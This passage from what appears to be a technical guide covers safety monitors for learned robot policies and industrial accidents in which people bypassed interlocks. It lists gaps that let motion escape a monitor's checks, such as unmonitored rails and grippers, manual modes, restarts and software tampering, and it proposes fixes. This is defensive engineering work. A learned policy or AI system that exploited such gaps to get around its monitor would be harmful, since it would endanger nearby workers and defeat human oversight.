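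The racing car shows how cautious predictions can lead to frequent interventions. Its monitor assumes that the policy will hold the current steering angle for a full second. At 1 m/s the car travels a metre in that time, but most of the physical track was less than a metre wide, so the monitor could predict a crash when the car was only starting a normal bend. The monitor prevented collisions in all 80 physical runs, but the policies controlled the car only 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the settings, and the backup drove the rest. At 1 m/s, one policy was in control 95% of the time in simulation, where the track was at least 2 m wide, but only 14% to 18% of the time on the physical track. Some of the interventions were probably justified, because the policies also drove less well outside simulation.

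Better prediction can reduce false stops without weakening the envelope. The failsafe methods described earlier assume only one short step of the policy's motion followed by a stop, so they don't have to predict a whole second of the policy's behavior. If logs show that one limit causes most of the stops, engineers can examine that limit and leave the others alone. Anyone who wants to widen a limit should have to repeat the tests that justified it.

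People sometimes bypass protection that gets in the way of their work. Safety and OSHA News' *OSHA case study* describes a 2015 inspection of a car-parts factory by the US workplace safety regulator. Managers had bypassed the devices that stopped the robots when someone opened a cell. Employees had learned to do the same, and to meet production deadlines they went in to clear jams while the robots were moving. A robot struck one employee and bruised his arm.

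Safety Solutions' *Company, director fined after worker trapped beneath hoist* reports a worse outcome in Australia, where a worker suffered serious back and leg injuries while trying to clear a malfunction in a robotic hoist. Inspectors from WorkSafe Victoria, the state regulator, found that someone had bypassed the interlocks on nearby gates, so people could open the gates without shutting off the machines.

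Awkward design, like production pressure, can lead people to bypass safeguards. According to HSE's *Six-figure fine for fish processing company after supervisor suffered life-threatening injuries*, a British supervisor removed a panel in 2024 because an interlocked gate was hard to open. On his way to clear a blockage, he set off a sensor that restarted the machine. In HRreview's *Firm fined after robot injures worker*, a solid guard blocked maintenance staff's view of a robot's working cycle, so they commonly watched from inside the guarded area. After a robot struck one man in the throat, the company installed large viewing panels.

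These cases involve physical guards and conventional machinery, and none of the accounts mentions a learned policy. The evidence on how software monitors for learned policies fail comes from laboratories and simulations. The reasons for bypassing a guard (deadlines, jams, a poor view) would apply equally to a software monitor, but how often such bypassing happens is unknown. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, from NIOSH, the US occupational safety research institute, explains that robot injuries have no standard classification code. Injury data systems also lack details of how each incident occurred.

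### Paths around the monitor

A monitor can work perfectly and still miss a movement it does not check. Suppose an arm stands on a motorized rail, but the monitor reads only the arm's joints. If the rail moves the base by 300 mm, a tool that the monitor places 100 mm inside the workspace may be 200 mm outside it. A gripper on a separate connection creates a similar gap, because the policy could drop a part while every arm command stays within its limits. Engineers should list everything that can move and send each one a harmless command that the monitor ought to reject.

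Manual modes often bypass the monitor because it can block an operator from bringing the arm back into the workspace. Liu and colleagues' position check, for example, requires each step to end inside the workspace and to be no longer than 5 mm along any axis. If the arm is 20 mm outside, no single step can meet both conditions, so the monitor rejects every attempt to bring it back. An operator will then want to turn the monitor off. A better design would be a recovery mode that permits slow movements towards the workspace and keeps the other checks running.

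Restarts need their own checks. If someone pushes an unpowered arm 150 mm away from its last target, and the controller still has that target when power returns, a stiffness of 2,000 N/m produces a pull of 300 N unless another limit caps the force. The program should discard the rest of the old action chunk and set the target to the arm's measured position before it enables the motors. Anyone who can alter the monitor's software or settings can disable it, so both need protection against tampering.

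Physical safeguards can have gaps of the same kind. In *Working with robots*, Etherton and Collins (1990) investigated two deaths in cells whose interlocked gates were meant to stop the robot. Both cells also had openings that let a person enter without using the gate, and in one, only half of a folding gate had an interlock. In the other, the robot stalled against the man but kept pressing on his chest, and colleagues freed him about 30 minutes after it trapped him. After one of the deaths, the company added a time limit to each programmed movement, and the robot loses drive power if it exceeds the limit. A monitor for a learned policy could likewise compare commanded with measured motion and respond when the arm stops making progress.

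Adding equipment to a machine can create a way to reach a hazard without triggering the existing safeguard. MIFACE's *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, a report from Michigan's programme for investigating workplace deaths, describes a robot that a company had added to a moulding machine six to eight months before the accident. Opening the operator's gate stopped the robot, but the space it crossed above the machine had no guard. A worker climbed up, apparently to look for tools, and the robot crushed his head. The company had told staff to keep out of the area but had not assessed the risks when it installed the robot.

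Several people have died when a robot restarted while they were inside its cell. In 2016 a machine operator and three colleagues entered a cell at an Alabama car-parts factory to clear a sensor fault. According to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023), a robot restarted abruptly and crushed the operator. OSHA blamed a failure to lock out the equipment, which means isolating its power so that nobody can turn it back on. Michigan State University describes another death, in which a worker was kneeling inside while the gate was closed with its key inserted and the machine was in automatic mode. He had not put his own lock on the key.

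A person can still be inside the cell when the gate is closed and every joint is within the monitor's limits. Before a restart, someone outside the cell has to check that everyone has left and then start the robot deliberately. Anyone who goes in should carry the key or fit a personal lock, so that nobody else can restart the robot while they are inside.
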